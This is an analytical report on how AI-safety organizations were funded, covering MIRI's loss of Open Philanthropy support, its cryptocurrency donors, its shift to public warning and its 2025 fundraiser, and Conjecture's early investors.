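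Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong, gave a harsher account in a podcast interview. According to the host's summary in Aceso Under Glass' *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), Habryka claimed that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, which severely limited what Open Philanthropy could fund. In his account, a project had to be *obviously* safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. Habryka had a stake in the dispute, since Open Philanthropy had stopped funding all of Lightcone's work except LessWrong.

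In a comment after the June announcement, he put MIRI first in a list of organizations that he believed could no longer get money from Open Philanthropy. He labeled the comment as partly speculation and did not report that MIRI had applied and been turned down. Another critic in that discussion alleged that Open Philanthropy had tried to restrain people who wanted to explain the dangers of AI bluntly to policymakers. This critic assumed Open Philanthropy would say it had thought those people too inexperienced and the possible harm too great. If the allegation is true, expressing alarm was a disadvantage with the field's largest funder, although the real objection may have been inexperience.

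Open Philanthropy's staff disputed much of this. Muehlhauser wrote that people could not infer the reason for a refusal from the refusal itself, and that most of the guesses he had heard about Open Philanthropy's refusals were wrong. He said staff often turned down work they considered good because another funder suited it better. He added that Open Philanthropy had helped move tens of millions of dollars from other donors to work on catastrophic risks over the previous year, including to some groups that Good Ventures had stopped funding. He did confirm that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-center advocacy on AI policy. Habryka replied that this advice to other donors moved little money compared with what Good Ventures gave, so a group that Good Ventures would not support was still likely to go unfunded.

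Some readers doubted that reputation was the main issue. One thought Moskovitz simply did not want to be responsible for work he did not endorse, and Moskovitz replied that this was part of his thinking. He also accepted Habryka's report that his decisions had made some Open Philanthropy staff more cautious. He said he had not intended this and would try to reduce it.

Whoever is right about Moskovitz's motives, the change Habryka described came too late to explain why MIRI's grants ended. Habryka placed it no earlier than mid-2023, but MIRI received its last general-support grant in 2020, and the two years that grant covered had ended by 2022. A new concern about reputation might help explain why Open Philanthropy did not resume funding MIRI once MIRI's savings ran down. But any objection Moskovitz had to MIRI cannot have lasted long, because he gave it $10 million in early 2026.

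## How much of the money came from cryptocurrency, and did it follow the market?

About 39% of the contributions that MIRI recorded from 2010 to 2024 were in cryptocurrency, and donors made most of these gifts when prices were high. Cryptocurrency prices are therefore an alternative explanation for the swings in MIRI's income.

The table lists the largest known gifts. Ether is the currency of the Ethereum network, XRP is the currency of the payment network Ripple, and MKR is a token whose holders vote on how to run MakerDAO, a project built on Ethereum.

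| Date | Donor | Gift | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2013–14 | Jed McCaleb | XRP | $525,000 |
| May 2017 | Anonymous investor | Ether | $1.01 million |
| December 2017 | Vitalik Buterin | Ether | $763,970 |
| December 2017 | Christian Calderon | Bitcoin | $367,575 |
| December 2017 | Dan Smith, Tom Crowley and Martin Crowley | Bitcoin | $295,899 |
| December 2017 | Marius van Voorden | Bitcoin | $59,251 |
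| By August 2018 | A second anonymous investor | Cryptocurrency | $1.02 million |
| May 2021 | The anonymous investor of 2017 | 3,001 MKR | $15,592,829 |
| May 2021 | Vitalik Buterin | 1,050 ether | $4,378,159 |
| Probably before May 2021 | Alameda Research | Form unknown | $132,226 |

MIRI also published cryptocurrency's share of all contributions for two years. The figure is about 42% in MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) and 23% in MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019). Adding McCaleb's gift and the two gifts of 2021 gives, in millions of dollars,

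0.53 + 2.46 + 1.17 + 19.97 = 24.13.

The two gifts of May 2021 equal 32% of all contributions over the fifteen years. Cryptocurrency made up about 10% of the rest. The true figures are a little higher because the sum leaves out small gifts in other years. It also leaves out the share of the 2020 grant attributed to Ben Delo, which he never paid.

Early bitcoin gifts were mostly small. One supporter, commenting on a December 2013 appeal, reported giving 0.1 bitcoin left over in an online wallet. McCaleb's gift of XRP was far larger and made up a third of what MIRI raised that fundraising year. CoinDesk's *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity* reports that Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, had written to McCaleb only for advice on accepting XRP, and learned that McCaleb was already thinking of giving some.

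The gift left MIRI with more XRP than it thought prudent to hold, so it offered in a blog post to sell some to its supporters (MIRI, 2014). By late March 2014 it had sold about a quarter of the holding for $227,000, which valued the whole gift at roughly $908,000. At the price CoinDesk reported, McCaleb had given about 26 million XRP. That much XRP would briefly have been worth more than $75 million in January 2018, more than MIRI recorded from all its donors between 2010 and 2024.

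### Ether's price when the gifts arrived

Holders of ether and related tokens gave most of the money, so ether's price is a fair guide to these donors' wealth. The prices below are approximate, except for the May 2021 price, which comes from the value MIRI assigned to Buterin's gift.

| Time | Price of one ether | Cryptocurrency given to MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | $8 | No large gift known |
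| May 2017 | $80 to $230 | $1.01 million |
| Late December 2017 | $750 | About $1.65 million in the fundraiser |
| December 2018 | $85 to $150 | About $57,000 in the fundraiser |
| May 2021 | $4,170 | $19.97 million |
| December 2022 | $1,200 | No large gift known |
| December 2025 | $3,000 | Amount unknown |

Donations to MIRI from cryptocurrency holders fell with the market between its 2017 and 2018 fundraisers. MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018) reports that cryptocurrency made up 66% of the $2.5 million raised in the December 2017 campaign. A year later, ether had lost about four-fifths of its value, and cryptocurrency holders gave only about 6% of the $951,817 total. MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019) attributed the change to lower prices. Other donors gave slightly more in 2018 than in 2017, so the drop in the total came entirely from cryptocurrency donors.

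One large gift doesn't fit the pattern well. MIRI (2018) announced a $1.02 million donation from the second anonymous investor at the start of September 2018, when ether was about 80% below its January peak. The donor lived in Canada and gave through a fund that had recently begun offering Canadians a tax benefit for supporting MIRI. That benefit may explain the timing better than the market does.

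Recent changes in the price of cryptocurrency seem to matter more than the price itself. In December 2025 ether was worth four times as much as in December 2017, but it had dropped from nearly $5,000 in August. MIRI said that cryptocurrency markets had been down for much of that quarter, and that this may have reduced giving from a group that had been generous in boom years. This is plausible, but MIRI did not say how much of the $1.8 million from individuals came from cryptocurrency. If little of it did, MIRI's other donors gave about twice as much as in the 2017 fundraiser.

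Large gifts have not always followed high prices, either. Bitcoin first passed $100,000 in December 2024, but MIRI's contributions that year were the lowest in the table of its tax returns. MIRI was not running a fundraiser then, but it was not running one in May 2021 either, when it received a surprise gift from Buterin. By 2024, though, MIRI had more savings than before the 2021 gifts and had begun warning the public. The absence of large cryptocurrency gifts in 2024 is weak evidence that these donors were not waiting for MIRI to become more outspoken.

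### Why people give in a boom

The simplest reason for donations to follow the market is that rising prices make holders suddenly wealthy. Someone who held $10,000 of ether at the start of 2017 had more than $900,000 by the end of the year. In December 2017 Buterin gave $763,970, then worth about 1,000 ether, and in 2021 he gave 1,050 ether. That was about 5% more ether, but it was worth almost six times as much in dollars because the price had risen.

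Tax is another reason to donate coins during a boom. Suppose an American bought coins for $10,000 and they are now worth $1 million. Selling them could cost about $236,000 in federal tax, leaving $764,000 to give away. If the donor gives the coins to MIRI instead, MIRI can sell them tax-free and keep the full $1 million, and the donor can usually deduct that amount from taxable income, up to a yearly limit. The deduction is most useful in a year when the donor has also sold other coins at a large profit, which is most common in a boom.

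But American tax law cannot explain the biggest gifts. MIRI counted the first anonymous investor's 2017 gift as international support, the second investor was in Canada, and Buterin is a Canadian who has lived mostly outside the United States. Other countries' tax rules, which vary widely, may have mattered to these donors.

Donors may also give at once if they expect prices to fall, or wait if they expect a recovery. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* reports that some donors told staff they were waiting for a better ether price. It also gives several other possible reasons for that year's poor result, including MIRI's decision to keep its research private and a change in American tax law, without ranking them.

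Charities also ask for more during booms. In its December 2013 appeal, MIRI invited gifts of bitcoin and XRP and pointed out that both had "recently jumped in value". Peter Thiel was then offering to add three dollars for every dollar from a new large donor, which gave new large donors whose coins had risen a second reason to give that month.

When MIRI (2017) set its targets for that December, it left out large surprise gifts because it thought it "unwise to bank on unpredictable windfalls". After the cryptocurrency donations arrived, it spent $3.75 million in 2018 instead of the $2.8 million it had planned, partly on recruiting workshops, interns, a new office and raises for staff whose pay was well below market rates. The 2017 boom therefore affected MIRI's size for longer than it affected donations.

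### Two people gave 90% of it

The first anonymous investor and Buterin together gave about $21.7 million of the $24.1 million. The apparent link between MIRI's income and the market therefore depends largely on when these two people gave, and they made their largest gifts within days of each other. If the investor had given the MKR a year later, after prices had fallen, the table above would show a much weaker pattern.

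MIRI has received large sums in only three cryptocurrency booms, in 2013, 2017 and 2021. Both 2021 gifts came near a peak, and ether lost about half its value over the following two weeks. The donors may have foreseen a fall, or they may have been lucky.

Buterin appears to have given MIRI little or nothing since his gift in May 2021. MIRI wrote that month that he had previously given over $1 million. Subtracting the May gift from his lifetime total on MIRI's list of contributors leaves $1,033,057, which those earlier donations can fully explain. He may have lost interest in MIRI or thought that an organization with almost $30 million didn't need more.

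### FTX and Alameda Research

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent supporter of effective altruism. It collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. When a company goes bankrupt, the people managing its estate can try to take back gifts it made earlier, since the money may have belonged to its customers. These *clawback* claims worried many AI safety nonprofits.

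Claims to recover money after FTX collapsed posed little risk to MIRI. Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, gave MIRI $132,226, about 0.2% of its contributions from 2010 to 2024. In April 2026 MIRI listed Alameda as a past contributor rather than a recent one, so nearly all of the money must have come before May 2021, at least eighteen months before the collapse. No claim against MIRI appears to have become public.

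Other groups were more exposed to FTX. Its estate considered trying to recover $6.5 million that Bankman-Fried had given to the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, according to GZERO Media. Lightcone Infrastructure had received about $4 million and had spent almost all of it by the time FTX failed. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a past funder of MIRI, announced that it had returned all its FTX money. BERI's known grants to MIRI date from 2017, 2019 and 2020, before FTX set up its main grantmaking fund, so they are unlikely to have included FTX money.

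FTX's grants to other groups could still have helped MIRI indirectly, by leaving donors who would have supported those groups with more to give to MIRI. But MIRI recorded only $1.6 million in contributions in 2022, the year FTX gave most heavily, so any such benefit was probably small.

### Buterin's dog coins and the Future of Life Institute

Buterin's largest gift to an AI safety organization went to the Future of Life Institute and was worth far more than he expected. In 2021 the creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, sent SHIB tokens to his public wallet without asking him, so that they could advertise that he owned half the supply. Malwa (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI*, retold Buterin's account of what followed.

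The tokens were soon worth over $1 billion on paper. Buterin thought the price was a bubble and hurried to sell before it burst. He sold what he could for ether and gave $50 million to GiveWell. MIRI received its 1,050 ether during the same round of giving, probably from the same windfall. GiveWell received more than eleven times as much as MIRI, which suggests that AI risk was one of several concerns for Buterin rather than his main one.

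Buterin then gave half of the remaining SHIB to CryptoRelief, a fund for fighting COVID-19 in India, and half to the Future of Life Institute. He expected the institute to get $10–25 million for its tokens. A large holding usually sells for much less than its book value, because there are few buyers and each sale pushes the price down. But the institute raised about $500 million, about eight times what MIRI recorded from all its donors between 2010 and 2024.

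On March 13, 2026, Buterin published a statement on X distancing himself from what the institute had become. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?* reprinted long passages from it. He recalled that in 2021 the institute had shown him a plan covering biological, nuclear and AI risks, along with work to promote peace and help people find out the truth. It had since made cultural and political campaigning its main method. He said the institute justified this by arguing that human-level AI was approaching fast and that it had to counter the lobbying budgets of large AI companies.

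Buterin feared that large, coordinated political campaigns could produce results that were "both authoritarian and fragile", even if nobody intended it. His example was the institute's efforts to make AI models and DNA-synthesis machines refuse dangerous requests. People can get around such safeguards, so he thought relying on them could lead to a ban on open-source AI, and then to support for one supposedly good company that dominates the world. He also objected that governments usually exempt their own security agencies from restrictions on dangerous technology, although those agencies are often a source of the danger.

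Buterin would rather pay for technology that makes society harder to damage. MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin explains $500M SHIB donation, distances himself from AI safety lobbying* (2026) lists stronger cybersecurity, secure hardware and tools for detecting pandemics as examples. He did praise the institute's recent declaration on keeping humans in charge of AI, which had united people from across the political spectrum and from several countries.

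Buterin still worries about AI. Francis's *Crypto Bubble Check* (2026) reported that in November 2026 he supported slowing the race to build AI data centers. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) described an essay in which he argued against letting one supposedly safe laboratory gain a decisive lead, and favored international oversight among other checks. He disagreed with the institute more about its methods and the concentration of power than about how dangerous AI is.

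The institute won the SHIB gift with a broad plan and took up political campaigning afterwards, so the gift is poor evidence that alarming messages attract donations. It does show that a windfall can pay for years of campaigning whether or not the donor approves, since Buterin could complain about how the institute used the money but couldn't stop it after giving the tokens away.

### Did these donors share MIRI's alarm or its community?

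Every large cryptocurrency gift in the table came before MIRI turned to warning the public, so none can have been a reward for doing so. Yudkowsky had been writing about the danger for years, and his arguments may have persuaded some of these donors. But at the time MIRI was offering them research, much of which it kept private after 2018.

The evidence for a shared community is stronger. For MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), Muehlhauser asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 that year how they first came across MIRI. Of about 35 who replied, 21 named Yudkowsky's blog posts and four named his Harry Potter fan fiction. Nearly all thought MIRI's mission was highly important, and about half also mentioned excitement about its new technical research. Muehlhauser found it very hard to win donors who did not already know the ideas of effective altruism or AI risk. The survey covered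 large donors in general, not only those who held cryptocurrency.

A small contest in November 2018 gives more direct evidence about holders of ether. A company called WeTrust matched gifts of ether to 18 nonprofits, using a formula Buterin had helped devise that favors charities with many donors. In its published form, a charity's total rises with the square of the number of equal gifts, so 64 gifts would bring in about eight times as much as 22 gifts of the same size. MIRI received 64 qualifying gifts and the runner-up 22, and MIRI collected over 91% of the matching money. MIRI raised only a little over $31,000 from the contest, but it evidently had an unusually large following among Ethereum users.

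Buterin belongs to that following in some respects. In June 2022 he wrote that he wanted to make the world more like dath ilan, a fictional parallel Earth invented by Yudkowsky (Fortune, 2022). He liked the idea that rich people there gain status by funding public goods instead of buying luxuries. He was praising Yudkowsky's ideas about society, so the remark is not evidence of whether he accepts Yudkowsky's forecasts about AI.

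Other donors seem to have shared less of MIRI's outlook. Smith and the two Crowleys, who were professional poker players, used their bitcoin to match donations to ten charities, including GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people, and the Good Food Institute. McCaleb admired MIRI's research in 2013, but in 2026 he announced he would put $1 billion into building human-level AI modeled on the brain, according to MEXC's *Ripple Founder Pivots $1 Billion From XRP Fortune Into New Investment* (2026). That is about 1,300 times what he has given MIRI, which now wants governments to halt such work.

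## How was MIRI's turn to public warning paid for, and how did donors respond?

Donations from 2020 and 2021, when MIRI was still mainly a research group, paid for most of its first two years of public warning. MIRI barely tested what donors thought of the change until December 2025, when it held its first fundraiser in six years. About 350 people, roughly as many as in 2018, gave $1.8 million. Two more donors gave $12.9 million in early 2026.

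### From research to warning

When MIRI last ran a fundraiser, in 2019, it wanted to expand its research. It was about to have 20 research staff and told supporters it expected to add around ten more by the end of 2021. The team was pursuing ideas from 2017, most of which MIRI kept private. It hoped to find a practical way to build AI whose reasoning people could understand, without relying on the training methods behind today's systems.

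At the end of 2019 MIRI still described "steady progress" on its research, though with disappointing results. A year later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that senior staff had become more pessimistic about the whole approach. In a passage that MIRI (2020) quoted on LessWrong, Soares wrote that the research had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. At that point MIRI still wanted to find better research, and in its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) it promised to search for "new angles of attack" on the alignment problem. MIRI also said that its finances were good and that it would not hold a fundraiser that winter.

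MIRI's search found nothing that the organization considered promising enough to become its new focus. In late 2021 its staff began to publish more of their private views, hoping that franker discussion would help the field think clearly. In an essay dated April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity die "with dignity". He proposed that people judge their work by how much it improved humanity's odds of survival, even if it raised a tiny chance only slightly.

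The essay's date let readers take it as a joke, but Yudkowsky made the same case seriously that June in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities". He wrote that he would settle for a method of building powerful, useful AI with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He thought nobody had a method nearly that safe.

Both essays were deeply pessimistic, but Yudkowsky wrote them for people who already followed AI safety, and neither asked governments to act. He called for government action in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute had published an open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest projects for six months, and Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought it asked for too little. In *Time*, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and said that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data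 center by airstrike.

MIRI (2024) also says it turned to awareness-raising and governance research in 2023. In January 2024 it published a strategy update that put policy and communications ahead of research. MIRI said in the update that it did not want to tie its identity to any particular strategy, and should drop one that turned out to be wrong. In May it gave its communications staff the goal of persuading the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide. MIRI and its Agent Foundations team parted ways soon afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out in September 2025.

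### Old gifts paid for new work

The table shows how much money MIRI had at each stage. The figures up to 2024 come from the tax returns that ProPublica collects.

| Year | Stage | Contributions ($ millions) | Net assets at year end ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | MIRI gives up its main research push | 7.63 | 9.56 |
| 2021 | MIRI looks for a new plan | 25.77 | 29.61 |
| 2022 | Yudkowsky publishes his bleakest essays | 1.60 | 23.76 |
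| 2023 | Yudkowsky calls for a worldwide halt | 1.20 | 19.66 |
| 2024 | MIRI puts policy and communications first | 0.60 | 15.24 |
| 2025 | The book and the fundraiser | 2.29 | About 12 |

(The last figure is an estimate. It adds the $1.8 million from December's donors to the $10 million that MIRI expected to have without them.)

MIRI's savings were largest just as it was running out of research ideas. It had $8.6 million at the end of 2019 and spent $14.5 million over the next two years. If it spent its older savings first, nearly everything it held at the end of 2021 came from gifts made in 2020 and 2021. The largest of these gifts were Open Philanthropy's last grant and the two cryptocurrency gifts of May 2021.

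MIRI spent $13.56 million in 2023 and 2024 combined, the first two years of its new strategy. According to the audited accounts that MIRI published, the money came from savings, investment returns, new contributions, and donated office space and other income, in that order (in millions of dollars):

8.52 + 2.96 + 1.80 + 0.28 = 13.56.

Savings and the returns on them therefore covered 85% of the spending, and new contributions covered 13%. More than two-thirds of those contributions were for AI Impacts rather than MIRI. Excluding AI Impacts' income and costs, new contributions covered about 5% of MIRI's spending.

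The donors of 2020 and 2021 had not chosen to fund a campaign, but by the end of 2022 virtually the only restriction left on MIRI's own money was on when it could spend the anonymous cryptocurrency investor's gift. MIRI could therefore change its strategy before finding out whether donors liked it, whereas a group that depended on yearly research grants would probably have had to find a funder first.

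### Six years without a fundraiser

MIRI's contributions fell every year from 2022 to 2024 as its warnings grew louder, but it did little fundraising. It spent $22,430 on fundraising in 2024, or 0.3% of its expenses, down from $158,442 the year before. MIRI had planned a fundraiser for 2024 but dropped it because it still had just over two years of reserves. It had spent less than expected that year, and its stocks and bonds had done well.

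The lack of fundraisers explains only part of the fall. A 2022 fundraiser that matched MIRI's best earlier one, which raised $2.5 million, would have brought the year's total to only $4.1 million, less than MIRI received in 2018, 2019 or 2020. The end of Open Philanthropy's general support caused most of the remaining gap.

Unprompted giving also shrank. MIRI's auditors list contributions separately from grants, and MIRI's *Independent Auditor's Report for 2023* (2024) gives $662,330 in contributions for 2022 and $278,992 for 2023. Contributions fell to $173,568 in 2024, 74% below 2022. Yudkowsky became much better known during this period, mainly for predicting extinction, so these gifts should have grown if alarm attracted money on its own. But donors could see from MIRI's accounts that it already had at least $15 million, so even those who admired the new strategy had good reason to give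 elsewhere.

At the end of 2024, MIRI wrote that its new strategy might be easier to fund than its research had been, because more people had heard of the danger and the argument was simpler. It also thought funding might be harder to find, which would force it to cut its plans drastically. It invited donations over the following months as an early sign of which was true. Apart from the December fundraiser, MIRI recorded only about $0.5 million in contributions in 2025.

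### What MIRI spent on warning people

MIRI spent about nine times as much on outreach in 2024 as in 2022. The table gives spending in millions of dollars, with MIRI's middle projection for 2026 in the last column.

| Purpose | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 3.58 | 5.10 | 3.25 | 2.3 |
| Outreach | 0.19 | 0.95 | 1.76 | 3.2 |
| Operations and fundraising | 1.59 | 1.03 | 1.47 | 2.6 |

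MIRI increased outreach from 4% of its spending in 2022 to 27% in 2024, and planned to raise it to about 40% in 2026. These shares understate the change because MIRI counts most of its policy work as research. Its Technical Governance Team, for example, studies how countries could verify that others were obeying an agreement to halt AI development.

Salaries made up 80% of MIRI's outreach spending in 2024, and only $250 went to advertising. By late 2025 it had about seven full-time communications staff, including Yudkowsky and Soares. Its $8 million budget for 2026 allowed for $0.6–1 million in new staff costs, and MIRI thought it might spend more than $10 million if it grew faster.

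MIRI also spent little on lobbying. On Schedule C of its 2024 tax return, it reported lobbying expenses of $56,933 that year and $232,701 in one earlier year. MIRI had opted into tax rules that limit a charity's lobbying according to its total spending. The earlier year was almost certainly 2023, because the choice to use these rules stays in force until the charity revokes it, and the return lists a limit for only one year before 2024. MIRI's limit in 2024 was $475,435, and it used 12% of that.

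All of this was direct lobbying, meaning contact with legislators or their staff about particular legislation. MIRI reported spending nothing on urging the public to contact legislators. The figures leave out much of its political work because the tax definition of lobbying is narrow. Explaining the dangers of superintelligence to a member of Congress usually doesn't count unless the speaker also takes a position on specific legislation.

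Oddly, MIRI's lobbying spending fell by three-quarters in 2024, the year it put policy first. A single grant may be the reason. MIRI gave other organizations $200,000 for outreach in 2023 and nothing in 2024. If MIRI intended the money for lobbying, the grant would account for most of its 2023 lobbying spending, but the accounts do not name the recipient.

In its 2025 appeal, MIRI told donors that the book had cost far more to produce and promote than it would earn. The authors had said before publication that they would never "see a dime" unless it did dramatically better than they expected. Any financial benefit to MIRI would come indirectly, from readers who decided to donate. MIRI also said that several members of Congress had told its staff that the book influenced their thinking.

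### The fundraiser of December 2025

The fundraiser was the first real test of whether donors would pay for MIRI's warnings. MIRI aimed to raise $6 million, with $4.4 million from donors and $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). It also set a stretch target of $10 million and described the campaign as especially important for its plans.

Donors gave $1,802,437, which was 41% of what MIRI had hoped to get from them. With SFF's money the total came to $3,402,437, or 57% of the main target. (MIRI also gives the total as $3,409,437, but that appears to be a slip, since the two parts add up to the lower figure.)

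| Donors | Number | Share of money | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning | 155 | 62% | About $7,200 |
| New | 195 | 38% | About $3,500 |

Most surprisingly, MIRI had about as many donors after reaching a mass audience as it had before. Its 2018 fundraiser drew 348 donors, when it had just announced that it would keep most of its new research private. By December 2025, MIRI had published a bestseller, and millions of people had seen interviews with the book's authors, but it ended up with about 350 donors. The true number was somewhat higher, because MIRI counts all anonymous donors as one. Still, the result suggests that alarming an audience does not easily turn it into donors.

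More than half of the donors were new, though, so MIRI did reach people who had not supported its research. They gave about $685,000. Even if the book and interviews had brought in all of them, their gifts would be well under half of what MIRI spent on outreach in 2024 alone. The number of returning donors suggests that many earlier supporters did not come back. Some may have disliked the new strategy, but any charity would probably lose touch with many of its donors after six years without a fundraiser.

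Those who did give were more generous than donors in 2018, with individual donations totaling nearly twice as much, or about 50% more after inflation. MIRI called the result the strongest in its history, but this depends on counting SFF's matching money. The $2.5 million that MIRI raised in December 2017 is worth about $3.3 million in 2025 prices. The 2025 campaign only narrowly beat that with the matching money and fell far short without it.

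SFF's offer probably increased what individuals gave. Some readers of MIRI's appeal questioned whether such an offer makes any difference, since a gift attracts no extra money if the charity would reach the limit anyway. But MIRI was far from sure to reach it. It had received only $514,853 before December 25, less than a third of the amount needed. Another $1,287,584 arrived in the last week of the year, including $582,427 on the final day.

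MIRI then announced that it had secured all of the matching money. Its first count in January was just over $1.6 million, barely above the limit, and later reviews added about $200,000 in December gifts. The matching offer may have prompted part of the late surge, although charities often receive many gifts in the last days of the tax year.

### What skeptical donors wanted to know

Several readers told MIRI why they hesitated to give. One asked for a list of its outputs and spending over the past several years. This reader thought secrecy might be acceptable to a few rich backers but was a poor way to raise money from the public.

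Duncan Sabien of MIRI replied that MIRI had no such list mainly because it wanted freedom to experiment, rather than because of secrecy. The reader was not satisfied, and pointed out that other groups with changing projects still tell donors which ones succeeded, which failed, and what the results show about the team.

Speaking for himself, Sabien considered the book a clear success. He said MIRI's projects had worked only when someone with a clear vision took charge, and that small, well-defined projects had succeeded more often than large or vague ones. But he admitted that he could not offer outsiders useful comparisons for judging MIRI's future projects, because it intended to try things it had never done before. The nearest example was the book, which had also been new to MIRI.

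The reader's complaint was reasonable. MIRI publishes audited accounts and gave donors a projected budget, which is more than many small groups do. But the accounts divide spending into broad categories, so a donor cannot tell from them how much the book cost or compare that with the book's effects.

Another reader doubted MIRI's judgment because Yudkowsky had been skeptical for years that neural networks would lead to human-level AI, yet his conclusions about the danger stayed the same when they became the leading approach. Sabien answered that the type of AI had never mattered much to the argument, just as someone can be confident that the chess program Stockfish will win without being able to predict its moves. The reader objected that a forecast of near-certain extinction has to depend on how the technology works, and also thought that MIRI's staff responded too badly to disagreement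 to be good advocates.

A third reader found it reasonable to say that advanced AI would be hard to make safe, but not that it would almost certainly kill everyone. The strength of MIRI's alarm gave this reader a reason to doubt it. The others mainly wanted evidence that MIRI was competent and that its projects worked, which a less alarmed group would also have had to provide.

### The two gifts of early 2026

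MIRI expected to spend much of 2026 raising the rest of its $6 million. But in January an anonymous donor contacted MIRI and offered $2.9 million to complete the goal. The shortfall then appeared to be about $2.8 million, because MIRI had not finished counting the December gifts. Shortly afterwards, Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. The two gifts totaled seven times what the 350 donors had given in December.

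The fundraiser and these two gifts brought in $16.3 million, which MIRI said had roughly tripled its reserves. MIRI had expected to have $10 million left, so the total would be about $26 million, enough for more than three years at its planned rate of spending. The two gifts alone should make 2026 MIRI's best year for contributions apart from 2021.

MIRI thanked Moskovitz by name and did not mention Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). This suggests that he gave personally, though a foundation or donor-advised fund could have made the payment on his behalf. MIRI's list of contributors does not show which, because at the end of April 2026 it included the $10 million neither under his name nor in Open Philanthropy's total.

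Moskovitz does not appear to have explained the gift in public. His best-known recent statement on AI came months later, on November 19, 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reposts part of a *New York Times* article in which Moskovitz, one of Anthropic's first investors, said that he and Cari Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing". He also said that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down.

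Moskovitz's statement is consistent with wanting to support MIRI, but it is weak evidence of why he did. A person can want companies to slow down without thinking that extinction is likely or that governments should ban superintelligence. The passage that Jacobine reposted gives no probability of disaster and does not mention MIRI. Moskovitz and Tuna had moved their Anthropic shares, now worth billions of dollars, to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling them. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of that money will go to groups that want to stop companies like Anthropic.

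Moskovitz's $10 million gift is the best evidence so far that a major donor will fund public warnings about AI, since those were MIRI's main work by 2026. But he and Tuna had already funded MIRI through Open Philanthropy when it was doing research. He may have given because he had come to agree with its warnings, or simply because he wanted to help an organization he had long supported when it ran short of money. Without his gift, MIRI would have raised $6.3 million that winter, slightly more than its main target.

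## Why did venture capitalists fund Conjecture?

The investors bought part of a company, so unlike MIRI's donors, who got no financial return, they had a reason to ask whether it would ever make a profit. Conjecture's founders had raised their first money by April 2022, while saying that they expected advanced AI soon and that making it safe was an unsolved problem. The investors were probably betting on the founders and on a future market for safer AI, though only one of them seems to have explained the decision publicly.

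### Seven named investors and no product

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour had a team of four by late 2021. Endole's *Conjecture Ltd*, a summary of official filings, dates the company's registration to March 9, 2022. Conjecture (2022) announced the launch on April 8.

The version on LessWrong, *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*, names seven backers. They were Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software site GitHub; Daniel Gross, a startup investor; Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe; Arthur Breitman, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Tezos; the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy; and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX collapsed that November. Conjecture called their money venture capital, but most of the people it named were rich founders and engineers who also invest in startups. It said it had other backers and did not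 disclose how much anyone had invested.

The founders wrote that they assumed "short timelines" and thought the first AGI would probably come from current machine learning methods. They gave no probability of disaster and did not ask anyone to slow down. They formed a company because they thought it could raise money quickly while leaving them free to do alignment research. If many investors were interested, they could pick those who supported their mission and offer researchers several years of security.

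Conjecture had not yet decided what to sell. It might sell access to useful AI models, tools for studying what happens inside a neural network, or finished software. The company said it did not intend to push the limits of what AI could do, and did not think it would need to do so to make a profit.

### What an investor buys

A grantmaker judges a grant by the good it does, so research that anyone can read and use for free may be a complete success. An equity investor buys shares and makes money only if the company pays dividends or someone later buys the shares for more. Founders pitching to investors therefore have to promise a product that customers will pay for, or at least a company that somebody will want to own.

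Suppose an investor pays $2 million for 20% of a startup, which values the company at $10 million. If the investor makes ten such investments and nine return nothing, the tenth has to return $20 million for the investor to break even. The 20% stake is worth that much only if the company is worth $100 million.

If the investor also thought there was a 50% chance that AI would kill everyone before the payout, the successful company would have to be worth $200 million to justify the same investment. Donors, however, have more reason to fund work on reducing a risk when they think it is higher. A frightening forecast can therefore attract donors but deter investors, unless the investors think that fear of AI will bring in customers.

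Shares usually also come with votes, but Conjecture's founders gave up very little control. They held a supermajority of the voting shares and meant to keep it indefinitely, even if the company went public. Leahy was the only board member at launch, and his vote would count triple if the board grew. The founders said they had been very open with investors about this. Investors who backed a company with no product, and who had no power to change its course, must have trusted the founders a good deal or been fairly willing to lose their money.

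### How much they paid

In a June 2023 forum post about Conjecture, two anonymous critics estimated its 2022 funding at roughly $10 million, mostly from commercial investors. They knew of no later round but thought there might have been one. Conjecture's accounts suggest the total was much higher.

The figures for 2024 below come from Endole, and those for 2023 follow from the changes it reports.

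| | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash (£ millions) | 7.66 | 2.86 |
| Total assets (£ millions) | 8.94 | 4.34 |
| Total liabilities (£ millions) | 21.14 | 0.38 |
| Net assets (£ millions) | −12.20 | 3.96 |
| Employees | 25 | 21 |

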